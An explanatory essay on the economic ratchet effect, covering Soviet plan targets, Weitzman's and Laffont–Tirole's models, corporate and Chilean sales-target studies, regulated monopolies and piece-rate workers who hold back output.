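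## Soviet factories and company budgets: targets that rise with results

A Soviet factory manager who did well could expect a harder plan, rather than the better offer that a successful footballer or programmer can hope for. State planners set each factory's output target without knowing exactly how much it could produce, so they took its past output and added to it. This practice was known as planning "from the achieved level". Igor Birman, who had run the planning departments of two Soviet factories before moving to the United States, used the phrase as the title of a 1978 article.

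Economists named this the ratchet principle, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. Lecture notes by Grigoriadis link the effect to Joseph Berliner's 1952 study of the Soviet firm. By 1976, Weitzman called the principle "well-known" in *The new Soviet incentive model*.

### How factory managers responded

A Soviet manager received no bonus if his factory missed its plan, a large bonus if it met the plan, and only slightly more if it did better. Grigoriadis explains that this gave managers a reason to hide what their factories could do. Beating the plan by a wide margin earned little extra, and it could lead to a higher plan that the factory would miss.

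Weitzman distinguished two ways of hiding capacity. Before the planners fixed a target, the manager could understate what the factory could produce. After they fixed it, he could hold back output to get a smaller target next time. A target that was far too high could also reduce output, because a manager who was going to miss it anyway could miss it by more to get an easier one the following year.

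The planners could not abolish targets and pay for whatever a factory produced, because other factories needed its output and the planners had to know roughly how much was coming. Weitzman pointed out that too little of an intermediate good could be a disaster, while an unexpected surplus was practically worthless.

In 1980 David Granick used statistics to argue that Soviet planners did not raise targets in response to better results. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replied that East German planners had adjusted targets partly in response to performance, and that Granick's own Soviet sources showed the ratchet effect. Evidence about targets does not show how much output managers held back, because that depends on what an extra unit of output was worth to them.

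### How much of the bonus remains

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a manager who weighs a reward now against harder targets later. Let the factory earn a bonus of α for each unit by which its output y exceeds its target q. The next target rises by a fraction λ of the excess:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + λ(yₜ − qₜ)

The planners may also add a fixed amount each year, but this doesn't change the manager's choice because he can't affect the amount.

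Suppose the factory produces one extra unit this year and then returns to its usual output. The extra unit earns a bonus of α this year, but it also raises next year's target by λ, which reduces next year's bonus by αλ. The target is still higher by λ(1 − λ) the year after that, then by λ(1 − λ)², and so on. If λ is 0.4, the increases are 0.4, 0.24, 0.144 and so on, which add up to one. Without interest, the factory would eventually lose as much in later bonuses as it earned from the extra unit.

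At an interest rate of i, later losses matter less. (In the earlier notation, δ = 1/(1 + i).) Their present value is

αλ/(1 + i) + αλ(1 − λ)/(1 + i)² + … = αλ/(i + λ)

Subtracting this from α gives the effective bonus rate:

α × i/(i + λ)

With an interest rate of 10 percent and λ = 0.4, the effective bonus is one fifth of the stated bonus. If effort costs e²/40 and the stated rate is one, the manager exerts 4 units of effort instead of the efficient 20. To get 20 units, the planners would have to set the stated rate at five.

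The share of the bonus that the ratchet takes away, λ/(i + λ), is the same expression as the steady return to effort in Holmström's model when employers give a weight of λ to the latest result. If i is 0.1 and employers give the latest result a weight of 0.4, an extra unit of output brings a worker later pay worth 0.8, whereas if planners add 0.4 of that unit to the next target, the factory later loses 0.8 of the bonus it earned.

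The table shows the share of the stated bonus that remains in other cases.

| Share of the excess added to the target (λ) | Interest rate 5% | Interest rate 10% | Interest rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 9% | 17% |

Even a mild ratchet removes much of the incentive. At a 10 percent interest rate, raising λ from zero to 0.1 halves the effective bonus, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 only reduces the bonus from 20 to 17 percent of its value without a ratchet.

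These figures depend on when the target changes and how long the manager stays. If planners set next year's target before they know this year's output, a good result raises the target only from the year after next, and the manager keeps 27 percent of the bonus instead of 20. Like a career concern, the ratchet effect weakens as the end of the job approaches. A manager who will leave in three years keeps 33 percent, one who will leave next year keeps 64 percent, and one in his final year keeps all of it.

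In Weitzman's model the target falls after a bad year as readily as it rises after a good one, so strictly speaking it is not a ratchet. A target that never fell would discourage managers much more. Suppose a factory with such a target had been exactly meeting it, beat it by one unit, then went back to its old output. Its target would stay 0.4 units higher permanently, and it would lose four times the bonus it had earned for the extra unit.

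### What the fixed rule leaves out

The planner in this model follows a fixed rule. If output is steady, the target closes 40 percent of its remaining gap with output each year, until the bonus has almost disappeared. The manager still makes some effort, because producing one unit less would cost him the full α now and gain him only 0.8α later. The planner never infers from low output that he is holding back, or considers whether a different λ would serve her better.

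Roland and Szafarz (1990) objected that existing models assumed planners adjusted their expectations by a crude rule. They treated a plan as the planners' expectation of what a factory could produce, and argued that planners should form it rationally. A rational planner would allow for the output that managers held back, as employers in Holmström's model allow for the effort they expect. If the manager also knows more about the factory than the planner does, the planner has to choose terms that allow for what the manager may be hiding.

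Weitzman's bonus is also simpler than the Soviet one, which depended heavily on whether the factory met its plan. *The Ratchet* (1983) found that under the traditional Soviet scheme the ratchet usually, but not always, kept output below capacity. Bain, Miller and colleagues also questioned the conventional view that managers would produce less than they could, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*.

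In a two-year example, a factory manager has a target of 100 and can produce 110. Meeting the target earns him 30, and each unit above it earns 1 more but raises next year's target by 0.4. If he produces 110, he earns 40 this year and faces a target of 104. If he stops at 105, he earns 35 and faces a target of 102. If he is sure he can produce 110 again next year, he will then earn 36 in the first case and 38 in the second. Over the two years, he earns 76 by producing at capacity and 73 by holding back.

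Now suppose there is an even chance that a shortage of materials will limit next year's output to 102. In a shortage, he would miss a target of 104 and lose the whole bonus. His expected bonus next year is therefore 18 if he goes all out this year and 34 if he holds back. Over the two years, he can expect 69 from holding back and 58 from going all out. His main reason to hide capacity in this case is the risk of missing a later target.

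### The reform that fixed targets for five years

A Soviet reform that began in 1971 tried to address both problems Weitzman described. To discourage managers from understating what they could produce, planners gave each factory a tentative target and let it choose a higher or lower one. A higher target brought a larger planned bonus.

Suppose the tentative target is 100 and the planned bonus is 50. Each unit the factory adds to its target raises the planned bonus by 1. Each unit it produces above its chosen target earns 0.7, and each unit of shortfall costs 1.3. A factory that knows it will produce 110 gets 60 if it chooses a target of 110 but only 57 if it chooses 100 or 120, so it does best to tell the truth. At these rates, a factory that is unsure of its output will choose a target it has an even chance of meeting.

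To deal with the ratchet, planners were supposed to fix all the numbers at the start of a five-year plan and not change them. Weitzman thought this made the problem much less acute but didn't remove it, because factories still expected good results to bring a heavier burden in the next plan. The instructions also included vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had altered earlier incentive schemes to even out bonuses between factories.

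A longer commitment can also concentrate the problem in its final year. Suppose planners base the next five targets on the last year of the old plan, and raise each one by 0.4 for every extra unit produced in that year. During the first four years, the manager keeps the full bonus for extra output. In the fifth, each extra unit reduces his later bonuses by about one and a half times the bonus it earns, discounted at 10 percent interest, so he has reason to produce as little as he can get away with.

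### Higher targets and harder targets

Companies also use last year's results to set next year's targets. According to LSE Accounting's *Target Ratcheting*, earlier studies found that firms raise targets when managers exceed them, but lower them less, or not at all, when managers fall short. Economists often took this as evidence that managers hold back effort, but a manager may not mind a higher target if he expects to do better anyway.

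One reason targets rise is that a good year often reflects lasting changes. Kim, Matějka and Park (2023) give this reason in *Economic Determinants and Consequences of Performance Target Difficulty*, citing Leone and Rock (2002), *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting*. Suppose a division has a target of 100 and earns 110, and everyone expects half of the improvement to last. Expected earnings for next year are then 105. A new target of 108 would be harder to reach than the old one was, while 104 would be easier, although both are higher than 100.

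*The Ratchet Effect*, an article in *Management Science*, used this distinction to test for the ratchet effect among senior managers in nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Companies raised targets after good performance, but managers who had done well found their new targets easier. The study therefore rejected the idea that a ratchet effect was weakening their incentives. The pattern was stronger where successful managers had more private information about future results, and where companies could make more credible long-term commitments. The study also used a model to show that earlier tests could detect a ratchet effect where none existed.

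LSE Accounting reports similar results from a survey of 666 business entities. When managers had good records, firms often lowered their earnings targets after a miss and were reluctant to raise them after a success. When managers had poor records, firms raised their targets after a success and rarely lowered them after a miss. Targets were easier to reach in the more profitable entities. Wim Van der Stede, one of the researchers, suspects that firms cannot treat either group this way indefinitely.

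These surveys are strong evidence that companies don't routinely punish success, but weaker evidence that no manager gains by holding back. In the example above, half of the improvement is lasting, and a company that adds 0.4 of the excess to the target will set it at 104, one below what the manager expects to earn. If he had stopped at 105, the target would have been 102, three below what he expects. His good year made his target easier to meet, but holding back would have made it easier still. Researchers have to study managers' behavior to see whether they respond to this incentive.

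### Slowing down before the year ends

A manager who has had a good start to the year has the clearest reason to slow down, because he can meet this year's target and still limit next year's. Bouwens and Kroos, in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction* (2011), found this pattern among retail store managers. Managers with good sales in the first three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth, and those who did so were more likely to beat the next year's target.

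That fits the ratchet effect, but luck could produce a similar pattern. A store whose lucky run ends in the autumn will also start the year strongly and finish it weakly. Its low sales in the last quarter will hold down next year's target, which it may beat easily once sales return to normal.

Kim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the earnings of 630 large American companies between 2006 and 2014. They compared each quarter's share of annual earnings with its usual share for that company. An unusually strong third quarter was often followed by an unusually weak fourth, and vice versa. The swings were largest when the annual target was moderately difficult. One would expect this if targets influenced behaviour, because a manager has little reason to respond to a target he is certain to meet or miss. Some evidence suggested that most of the pattern came from executives reducing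 earnings after a good third quarter.

Missing the annual target reduced their chief executives' cash pay by an average of $714,000, or about 29 percent, and share grants and other pay by a further $639,000 over two years. But lower reported earnings do not necessarily mean that executives worked less, because they can move profit from one year to the next through accounting estimates. Leone and Rock examined this kind of response in their study of budgets. Shareholders lose less if an executive delays reporting a profit than if he delays making a sale.

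### A brake on sales at a Chilean drinks company

Better evidence that rising targets reduce real output comes from CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, studied its sales force of just over 600 people, who received about half of their pay for meeting monthly sales goals. Until August 2016, supervisors in the large cities set these goals at their own discretion, and some raised them sharply after good months while others barely raised them. CCU then merged its sales teams and applied one formula to everyone. The formula based 25 percent of each new goal on sales one month earlier, 15 percent on sales two months earlier, 10 percent on sales three months earlier, and 50 percent on sales in the same month a year earlier.

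These weights add up to one, so a salesperson who sells an extra crate this month will face goals that total one crate more over the following year. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, someone with steady sales keeps only about 5 percent of the reward for the extra crate.

However, the merger reduced ratcheting for some employees and increased it for others, because their supervisors had differed in how much they ratcheted targets before the formula applied. Bojilov and colleagues compared how these employees' sales changed. When ratcheting fell by one standard deviation, a typical difference between supervisors, sales rose by an average of 19 percent. They estimate that ending ratcheting would raise sales by 34 to 39 percent, which they regard as an upper limit because no company could credibly promise to ignore past sales.

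Going from no ratcheting to some did about twice as much damage as going from an average level to a high one. Likewise, in Weitzman's formula, most of the bonus disappears while λ is still small.

Daily sales after the merger give some idea of how people held back. The table compares them with sales on days when the salesperson was below 80 percent of the monthly goal.

| Share of the monthly goal already sold | Difference in daily sales |
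|---|---|
| 80–90% | −8.3% |
| 90–100% | −11.8% |
| 100–110% | −18.1% |
| 110–120% | −23.4% |
| Over 120% | −27.0% |

Part of this slowdown would probably have happened without a ratchet. CCU paid nothing extra for sales above about 125 percent of the goal, so salespeople close to that limit had little to gain from selling more. The cap does not easily explain why sales slowed before salespeople reached the goal. In a 2017 company document about negotiations with a salespeople's union, the union's leaders also described the company's way of setting goals as a "brake on sales".

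The comparison across supervisors is more convincing than the daily figures because it follows the same people through a change they expected to last and did not choose. Bojilov and colleagues also checked that the result did not come from who left the company or which supervisor people had worked for. The result may still not apply to the senior managers in the surveys, because CCU faces little competition for its workers, and a good salesperson who dislikes the new goals has few other employers to move to.

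### Promises and comparisons with peers

A company can limit the damage by promising, even informally, not to make full use of what it learns. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* describes a study of a bank by Jasmijn Bol and Jeremy Lill, who compared managers who trusted their supervisors with those who did not. If a manager with a target of 7 percent achieved 8 percent, his next target averaged 7.6 percent where trust was low and 7.27 percent where it was high. In Weitzman's formula, with interest at 10 percent, the manager keeps 14 percent of the bonus in the low-trust case and 27 percent in the high-trust case. Low-trust managers who had already met their annual target performed at 87 percent of the previous quarter's level, while high-trust managers worked more steadily. However, the study did not assign trust at random, and supervisors may be more trusting of people who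 work steadily.

Another approach is to base a manager's target on the results of similar managers, which he cannot influence. *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect* (Casas-Arce et al., 2018) and *Ratcheting and the Role of Relative Target Setting* (Aranda et al., 2014) both examine the use of peers' results.

Suppose a company has ten similar branches and raises every branch's target by 40 percent of the average amount by which the branches beat their targets. If one branch sells an extra unit, the average rises by only a tenth of a unit, so its manager loses only a tenth as much in later bonuses. He keeps 92 percent of the bonus for that unit, instead of the 20 percent he would keep if his target depended on his own branch's results. The company still learns from the ten results how much a typical branch can sell.

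The other nine branches bear the rest of the burden, so the managers as a group have as much reason to hold back as before. Whether they hold back may depend on whether they can coordinate. Bojilov and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Cardella and Depew in which people restricted their output when the experimenters measured each person's separately. When the experimenters measured only the group's output, people restricted it only if they could talk to one another.

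Peers' results are also a poor guide when branches differ in lasting ways. If targets are based on the average branch, a branch next to a new railway station will beat its target every year without much effort, and one that has lost its main customer will miss it however hard its manager works. The company can correct for this by giving some weight to each branch's own past results, but the more weight it gives them, the stronger the ratchet effect becomes.

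## A regulated firm that knows its own costs

The planners and companies in the last section mostly raised targets by a rule. A regulator can consider more carefully what good results mean, but the firm often knows its business better than she does. Withers (2018), in *Essays in Information Economics*, gives the example of an electricity monopoly. Every few years, the regulator examines the company's operating expenses and sets prices that cover them and give investors a fair return. If the company cuts its expenses now, it can expect lower prices after the next review, so it has little reason to cut them.

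*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; journal version 1985) modelled a planner who chooses the best terms she can in each period but cannot promise them in advance. Laffont and Tirole (1988) applied the idea to a regulator and allowed for many possible levels of efficiency instead of two. They found that the regulator could never learn exactly how efficient every firm was.

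### What the firm's knowledge is worth

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm carries out the same project in each of two years. The project costs

c = β − e

The project costs c = β − e, where β is the firm's type, meaning what the project would cost without any effort to save money, and e is that effort. (In this section c is the cost of the project, not the cost of effort.) The firm knows its type, which never changes. The regulator sees only c, which she repays along with a transfer. The firm's profit is the transfer minus the burden of its effort, which we take to be e²/2. A unit of effort saves one unit of cost, so efficient effort is 1. The firm can quit at any time and earn nothing.

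Suppose the firm's type is either 5 or 5.5. With efficient effort, the efficient firm can do the project for 4 and the costly firm for 4.5. Each needs a transfer of 0.5 to make up for its effort, and a regulator who knew the type would pay that amount. If she doesn't know the type, the efficient firm can pass for the costly one by letting its cost rise to 4.5. This takes only 0.5 units of effort, a burden of 0.125, so the firm keeps 0.375 of the transfer as profit, which economists call an information rent. To get the efficient firm to do the project for 4, the regulator has to pay it a transfer of 0.875.

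Rents are a problem because they are paid out of taxes that distort the economy. Suppose each unit of public money costs society 1.25 units. The regulator can then do better by asking the costly firm for less effort. If she lets it finish the project at a cost of 4.6, which takes effort of 0.9, the efficient firm would earn only 0.325 by imitating it. When the two types are equally likely, this is her best one-year scheme.

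### Why a regulator would promise to ignore what she learns

We saw in the first section that a regulator who can commit will offer the same scheme in both years. This looks wasteful, because she can infer from the first year's cost whether the firm is efficient or costly. In the second year she could stop paying the efficient firm a rent, and she could ask the costly firm for full effort.

But the efficient firm would foresee both changes. If it expects to lose its rent in the second year, it will reveal itself in the first only if the regulator pays it that rent in advance, so she saves nothing. If it expects her to ask the costly firm for full effort, it can gain 0.375 instead of 0.325 in the second year by posing as that firm, and she has to match the larger amount. The trade-off between effort and rent is therefore the same in both years, and so is her choice.

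This result depends on the firm's type being permanent. Laffont and Tirole note that if the type changed at random each year, a regulator who could commit to a contract could get efficient effort from the second year on. When it signed the contract, the firm would know no more than the regulator about its later costs, so it could not demand a rent for private information about them.

### Take the money and run

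Now suppose that the regulator cannot commit, and asks both firms for efficient effort in the first year. If the firm reports a cost of 4, she will know that it is efficient and leave it no profit in the second year. If it reports 4.5, she will believe that it is costly and offer it the same terms again. The efficient firm can therefore earn 0.375 in both years by passing for the costly one. To reveal itself, it needs a first-year transfer of

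0.5 + 0.375(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.9, this is about 1.21, which is enough to attract the costly firm too. The costly firm can reach a cost of 4 with 1.5 units of effort, a burden of 1.125, so it would make a profit of almost 0.09 and then quit before the regulator asked it to do the same again for 0.5. Economists call this strategy "take the money and run", and it is profitable whenever δ is above 2/3. The regulator can't prevent it by paying the costly firm more to report 4.5, because that would make reporting 4.5 more attractive to the efficient firm by the same amount.

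The regulator can still separate the two firms by moving their cost targets further apart. The costly firm always needs 0.5 more effort than the efficient firm to reach the same cost, so each further unit of saving burdens it by 0.5 more than it burdens the efficient firm. Over the gap between the targets, this extra burden must at least equal the efficient firm's later gain from hiding, 0.375δ, so the targets must be at least 0.75δ apart. With δ = 0.9, the gap must be 0.675 instead of 0.5. If the regulator keeps the efficient firm's target at 4 and lets the costly firm spend 4.675, the transfer she has to pay the efficient firm falls to 1.125, and the costly firm would gain nothing by taking the efficient firm's contract.

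With two types, the regulator's inability to commit does little harm in this example. A regulator who can commit but doesn't know the firm's type loses an average of 0.083 over the two years, compared with one who knows it. Without commitment, the best scheme that separates the firms sets targets of about 3.96 and 4.64 and loses 0.087. Setting a single target for both firms in the first year would lose 0.139.

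The regulator may also settle for incomplete information about the firm's type. Laffont and Tirole (1987), in *Comparative statics of the optimal dynamic incentive contract*, studied the case of two types and found schemes in which both types choose at random between the same two costs, so neither cost fully reveals which type the firm is.

### Paying a higher bonus to learn sooner

Freixas and colleagues studied a simpler scheme, in which the planner pays a factory a fixed sum plus a bonus of b for each unit of output. Suppose producing y units costs an efficient factory y²/4 and a costly one y²/2, so the efficient factory chooses to produce 2b units and the costly one b. The two types are equally likely. Each unit of public money costs 1.25, as before, and a unit of output is worth 1 to the planner after allowing for that cost. The best bonus for a single year is then 0.94.

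If the efficient factory hides by producing only b, it gives up 0.25b² this year but earns a rent next year. With δ = 0.9 again, that rent is worth 0.40 today if the planner has learned nothing and 0.45 if she is convinced that the factory is costly. With a bonus of 0.94, the efficient factory gives up only 0.22 by hiding, so it hides. It sometimes reveals itself once the bonus reaches about 1.26, and always does above about 1.34. Between these values it chooses at random, so low output makes the planner more confident, but not certain, that the factory is costly.

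The ratchet effect can thus lead a planner to offer stronger incentives at the start, to make it expensive for a factory to hide its low costs. Freixas and colleagues proved that the best first-year bonus is at least as high as the best bonus for a single year, as long as a higher bonus always makes hiding more expensive. A high-cost factory has no reason to collect a large first-year payment and then quit, because under a straight-line bonus it does best by producing the amount that suits its own costs.

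### Why no scheme can separate every type

Laffont and Tirole's main theorem concerns a firm whose type could be any number in a range, such as 5 to 5.5. Without commitment, no first-year scheme can lead every type to choose a different cost.

Suppose a contract did lead each type of firm to choose a different cost in the first year. The regulator would then know every firm's type exactly by the second year and leave it no profit. Consider a firm of type 5.20 that chooses the cost meant for type 5.21. If its own cost was the best choice for the first year alone, this small change would barely reduce its first-year profit, because profit changes little near its maximum. With efficient effort for everyone and a transfer that falls by one unit for each extra unit of cost, the firm would lose 0.00005. In the second year, the regulator would take it for a 5.21 and set terms that it could meet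 with 0.01 less effort, a gain worth about 0.009 today. The firm would therefore rather pass for the slightly worse type, and almost every other firm would do the same.

The regulator could try to prevent this by cutting the transfer more steeply as cost rises, by 1.9 units per unit of cost instead of 1. Passing for a worse type would then lose the firm about as much in the first year as it gained in the second. But the firm could now gain by choosing the cost meant for type 5.19, a slightly better type, which would earn it 0.019 more in transfers for about 0.010 more effort. The regulator would then set second-year terms too harsh for the firm, but it could quit and lose nothing, since it expected no profit that year. Any transfer steep enough to stop firms from passing for slightly worse types therefore also makes them pass for slightly better ones.

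This argument depends on the firm's option to quit. Laffont and Tirole contrast their model with Michael Spence's, in which people use education to signal ability. In Spence's model, a person gains about as much from being thought slightly more able as they lose from being thought slightly less able, so the right reward can balance the two. A regulated firm gains if the regulator thinks it slightly less efficient than it is, but it loses nothing if she thinks it more efficient, because it can quit.

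The two-type example shows how the theorem's result emerges as the number of types grows. Neighbouring types must choose costs far enough apart that neither wants to imitate the other. If types are d apart, their costs must differ by at least δ(1 − d/2), which rises towards δ as the types get closer. The table shows the result for types spread evenly between 5 and 5.5, with δ = 0.9.

| Number of types | Smallest gap between neighbouring costs | Smallest gap between lowest and highest cost |
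|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 4.3 |
| 11 | 0.88 | 8.8 |
| 51 | 0.90 | 44.8 |

With efficient effort, the highest and lowest costs would differ by only 0.5. To separate even 11 types, the regulator would have to demand absurdly high effort from some firms or deliberate waste from others. Separation is possible in principle with any finite number of types, but it soon stops being worthwhile as that number grows.

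### One target for everyone

A regulator could instead try sorting firms into a few bands, with one cost target for each. Laffont and Tirole show that, when effort costs e²/2, any two such targets must be at least δ apart. If types differ by much less than that, at least one target will be far from efficient for the firms that choose it. A single target wastes little in this case, because similar firms need similar effort to reach it. Laffont and Tirole therefore conclude that when the regulator's uncertainty is small, she will either give almost all firms the same target or use a complicated scheme in which even very different firms often choose the same cost. They could not prove that a single target was always best.

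The effects on effort are uneven. Suppose that every type between 5 and 5.5 is equally likely and public money again costs 1.25 per unit. The best single target for the first year is 4.3. The regulator learns nothing about the firm's type from this target, so in the second year she uses the scheme that would be best if there were only one year.

| Type | Effort in year 1 | Effort in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
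| 5 (most efficient) | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 5.25 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5.5 (least efficient) | 1.20 | 0.90 |

The most efficient firm coasts in the first year, as we would expect from the ratchet effect. But the least efficient firm works harder than is efficient, because the regulator anticipates the coasting and sets a demanding target to limit it. Average effort is 0.95 in both years, so the industry's average cost alone would show no sign of the ratchet effect.

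Here the regulator loses 0.134 over two years compared with one who knows every type. If she could commit, she would lose 0.115. Her inability to commit therefore raises this loss by about a sixth, or by less if a more complicated scheme would do better. The theorem rules out full learning, but the damage over two years may be modest.

### Price reviews in Chile

Some regulators fix prices for several years at a time, so a firm's reason to hold back should be strongest just before the next review, as it was under the Soviet five-year plans. Di Tella and Dyck (2008), in *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, found signs of this among Chilean electricity distributors. Their costs fell relative to their revenues after Chile introduced price caps. From 1989, however, costs followed a U-shape, falling strongly at first and then rising again every four years, when the regulator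 reviewed prices.

Di Tella and Dyck suggest strategic behaviour as a possible explanation. The regular timing makes this plausible, since ordinary changes in the price of fuel or labour are unlikely to follow the regulator's calendar. But the data are reported costs, which a company can raise in the review year through its accounting without reducing effort.

### Partial substitutes for commitment

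In the examples so far, the firm controls its cost exactly, so a single year's cost can fully reveal its type. Withers adds luck, so cost equals type minus effort plus noise. An efficient firm may then look costly even if it works hard, or look efficient even if it makes little effort.

Suppose the first year's accounts indicate the firm's true type only three times in four. In the two-type example, an efficient firm that works honestly then expects a rent of 0.26 in the second year, because the regulator remains unsure of its type. If it passes for the costly firm, it expects 0.33, so hiding its type gains it only 0.07, compared with 0.375 when costs reveal its type exactly. The regulator can therefore pay it much less to be honest, and the costly firm is no longer tempted to take the payment and quit.

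Noise also changes the pattern of effort. In most two-type models without noise, an efficient firm that reveals that it is efficient makes the efficient effort from the start. In Withers's model with noise, the efficient firm works less hard in the first year than in the second, which is closer to what people usually mean by the ratchet effect.

A government can also choose a regulator who will be less tempted to use what she learns. An ordinary regulator who learns that a firm has high costs wants to raise its output, which gives efficient firms more reason to exaggerate their costs. Fiocco and Strausz consider an independent regulator who cares only about consumers and is therefore less tempted to raise output. They find that this arrangement has drawbacks, because firms only partly reveal their costs, and that it works best when efficient firms are fairly common.

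Even a limited promise can help the regulator. Laffont and Tirole cite work by Baron and Besanko in which she cannot fix the later terms but has to treat the firm fairly, which lets her separate the types in the first period.

### When the relationship never ends

In a two-year relationship, the firm has only one later year in which to benefit from hiding its efficiency. If the relationship never ended, an efficient firm that passed for the costly one could earn 0.375 every year. With δ = 0.9, the future rents that the regulator would have to match would rise from 0.34 to 3.4, and the two cost targets would have to be at least 6.75 apart instead of 0.675.

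Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, analyzed such a relationship between an employer and a worker. The worker's cost of producing quality is either low or high, and only he knows which. The employer can commit to just one period at a time. If both are fairly impatient, she can learn his cost, either by offering terms that only a low-cost worker would accept or by offering two contracts each period until she can infer it from his choices.

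If the employer and worker are very patient, the employer either offers the same contract forever, one that a high-cost worker is just willing to accept, and never learns his cost, or immediately offers terms that drive a high-cost worker out. Her choice depends on how likely the worker is to have a low cost. If she can make a profit of 2 per period from a high-cost worker and 5 from a low-cost one, she offers the contract both would accept when the chance of a low cost is below 40 percent, and drives out high-cost workers when it is above. She can't keep both workers and learn which is which, because any payment large enough to make a low-cost worker reveal himself would also attract a high-cost worker who planned to take it and leave.

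This result assumes that a worker who turns down an offer leaves permanently. If he can refuse and come back next period, Gerardi and Maestri show that a patient employer can do almost as well as she would with commitment. A worker known to have a low cost can then refuse harsh terms without losing the job permanently, and he has good reason to, because if he accepts them once, the employer will expect him to accept them every time. His refusals protect the rent that she promised him for revealing his cost. However, there are many other equilibria too, so this outcome is not guaranteed.

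### Learning in bad times

Changing conditions can also let a principal learn an agent's cost. In *Progressive Learning* (2017), Acharya and Ortner study a principal who values an agent's work more in some periods than in others. Suppose the work is worth 6 in good times and 2 in bad times. It costs the agent either 1 or 3, and only he knows which. There are two periods. The second is equally likely to be good or bad, and it matters 1.5 times as much as the first. The chance that the agent has the low cost is less than 60 percent, so in good times the principal prefers to pay 3 and be sure that the agent works.

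If times are good now, the principal pays 3 and learns nothing. If times are bad, she does not want to hire a high-cost agent, so she can make an offer that only a low-cost agent would accept. By accepting, he gives up the chance to earn 3 for work that costs him 1 if good times follow. That chance is worth 1.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 to him, so she has to pay him 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. A high-cost agent refuses 2.5, so the principal learns the agent's cost from his response. If he accepts, she pays 2.5 for work worth 2, but she will save 2 if the next period is good, because she can then pay him 1 instead of 3.

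If good times were certain to follow, a low-cost agent would demand a payment of 4 to reveal that his cost is low. A high-cost agent would accept that payment too, so the principal could not tell them apart. The principal can therefore learn the agent's cost only when times are bad now and good times are not too likely to follow.

When the relationship is longer and there are more possible costs, the principal may learn a little in each bad spell, and in some cases she eventually learns everything. If conditions never changed, an agent who cares more about the future than the present would never reveal anything in this model. What the principal learns can also depend on the order of events. She may learn something in an early slump that saves her money for the rest of the relationship, while a principal who has good times early on may never learn it.

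Acharya and Ortner cite studies showing that workers' productivity rises after a recession and that recessions have lasting effects on pay, as the model predicts. Both findings have other possible explanations. For example, workers may work harder because they fear losing their jobs, and people who start their careers in a recession may get worse jobs.

### When other agents are watching

A principal who deals with many agents has a reputation to protect. In *Turning the Ratchet* (2024, revised in 2025), Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei study a principal who can commit to only one period at a time but whose agents all see how she treats each of them. If she breaks a promise to an agent who has revealed that his costs are low, other low-cost agents will go on hiding their costs. She may therefore keep her promises so that she can continue to learn which agents have low costs.

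For this to work, the principal must always have more to learn. In the best scheme that reveals anything, some low-cost agents reveal their costs in every period, and all of them do so eventually. An agent who does so begins a reward phase, in which he produces more than would be efficient and receives enough to cover a high-cost agent's costs. The principal would like to pay the whole reward at once, because she would then have no promise left to break. But too large a payment would again attract high-cost agents who would take it and leave, so she has to spread it over several periods. After that, she pays the agent only what his work costs him. His pay therefore jumps when he reveals his low costs and falls after the reward phase.

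The principal keeps her promises only if what she can still learn is worth more than the rewards she owes. Suppose q units of output are worth 2√q to her, and a high-cost agent produces them at a cost of 3 per unit. If low-cost agents can produce for 2 per unit, knowing that an agent has low costs raises the best possible profit from him by 0.167 per period. When everyone is very patient, the rewards needed to get him to reveal his costs can be as low as 0.14 on the same scale, so the scheme works. If low-cost agents need 2.5 per unit, knowing this raises profit by only 0.067 and the rewards are at least 0.085, so nobody reveals anything. The principal can therefore learn about agents more easily when their costs differ widely.

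Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that large retailers could use this mechanism with their thousands of suppliers, and that employers might benefit from letting staff compare notes. They also mention television actors and technology consultants whose pay rose after they proved their worth, then later fell. These cases fit the predicted pattern, but actors' pay may fall simply because their series is losing viewers.

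The argument fails if the principal has a fixed number of agents and everyone is very patient. Once the last agent had revealed what he knew, she would have nothing more to learn and would stop paying the rewards she owed. He would foresee this and reveal nothing, which would make the agent before him the last, and so on back to the first. If new agents keep arriving, she always has someone left to learn about, which can restore her incentive to pay. A regulator with a single electricity monopoly has no other firms to learn about, so she has to rely on the law, fixed review dates or her own uncertainty to protect a firm that cuts its costs.

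## Workers on piece rates who hold back output

A factory worker on a piece rate is in a similar position to the electricity monopoly, because his employer sets the price of his work and can lower it after seeing how much he produces. Stanley Mathewson's 1931 book *Restriction of Output among Unorganized Workers* collected accounts from American workers who deliberately produced less than they could. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes two of these accounts. In one department of a large tire plant, workers raised their earnings to $12 a day, and the company immediately cut the rate. The workers concluded that the company would pay at most $7 a day for the work, and took care not to earn more. A woman who had held many kinds of jobs said that the only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity".

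Suppose the rate is 10 cents a piece and a worker can make 120 pieces a day. If he does, he earns $12 a day at first. The company then cuts the rate to just under 6 cents to bring his pay down to $7. From then on he has to make 120 pieces to earn the $7 he could have earned at the old rate by stopping at 70.

Workers could often guess how much they could earn before the company cut the piece rate. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, cite a 1980 study by Clawson, who found that workers compared their earnings with the company's daily wage and learned from experience what percentage above it would lead to a cut. An employer who had promised not to cut the rate could get round the promise by giving the job to new workers at a lower rate, moving the existing workers to jobs with new rates, or reclassifying the job.

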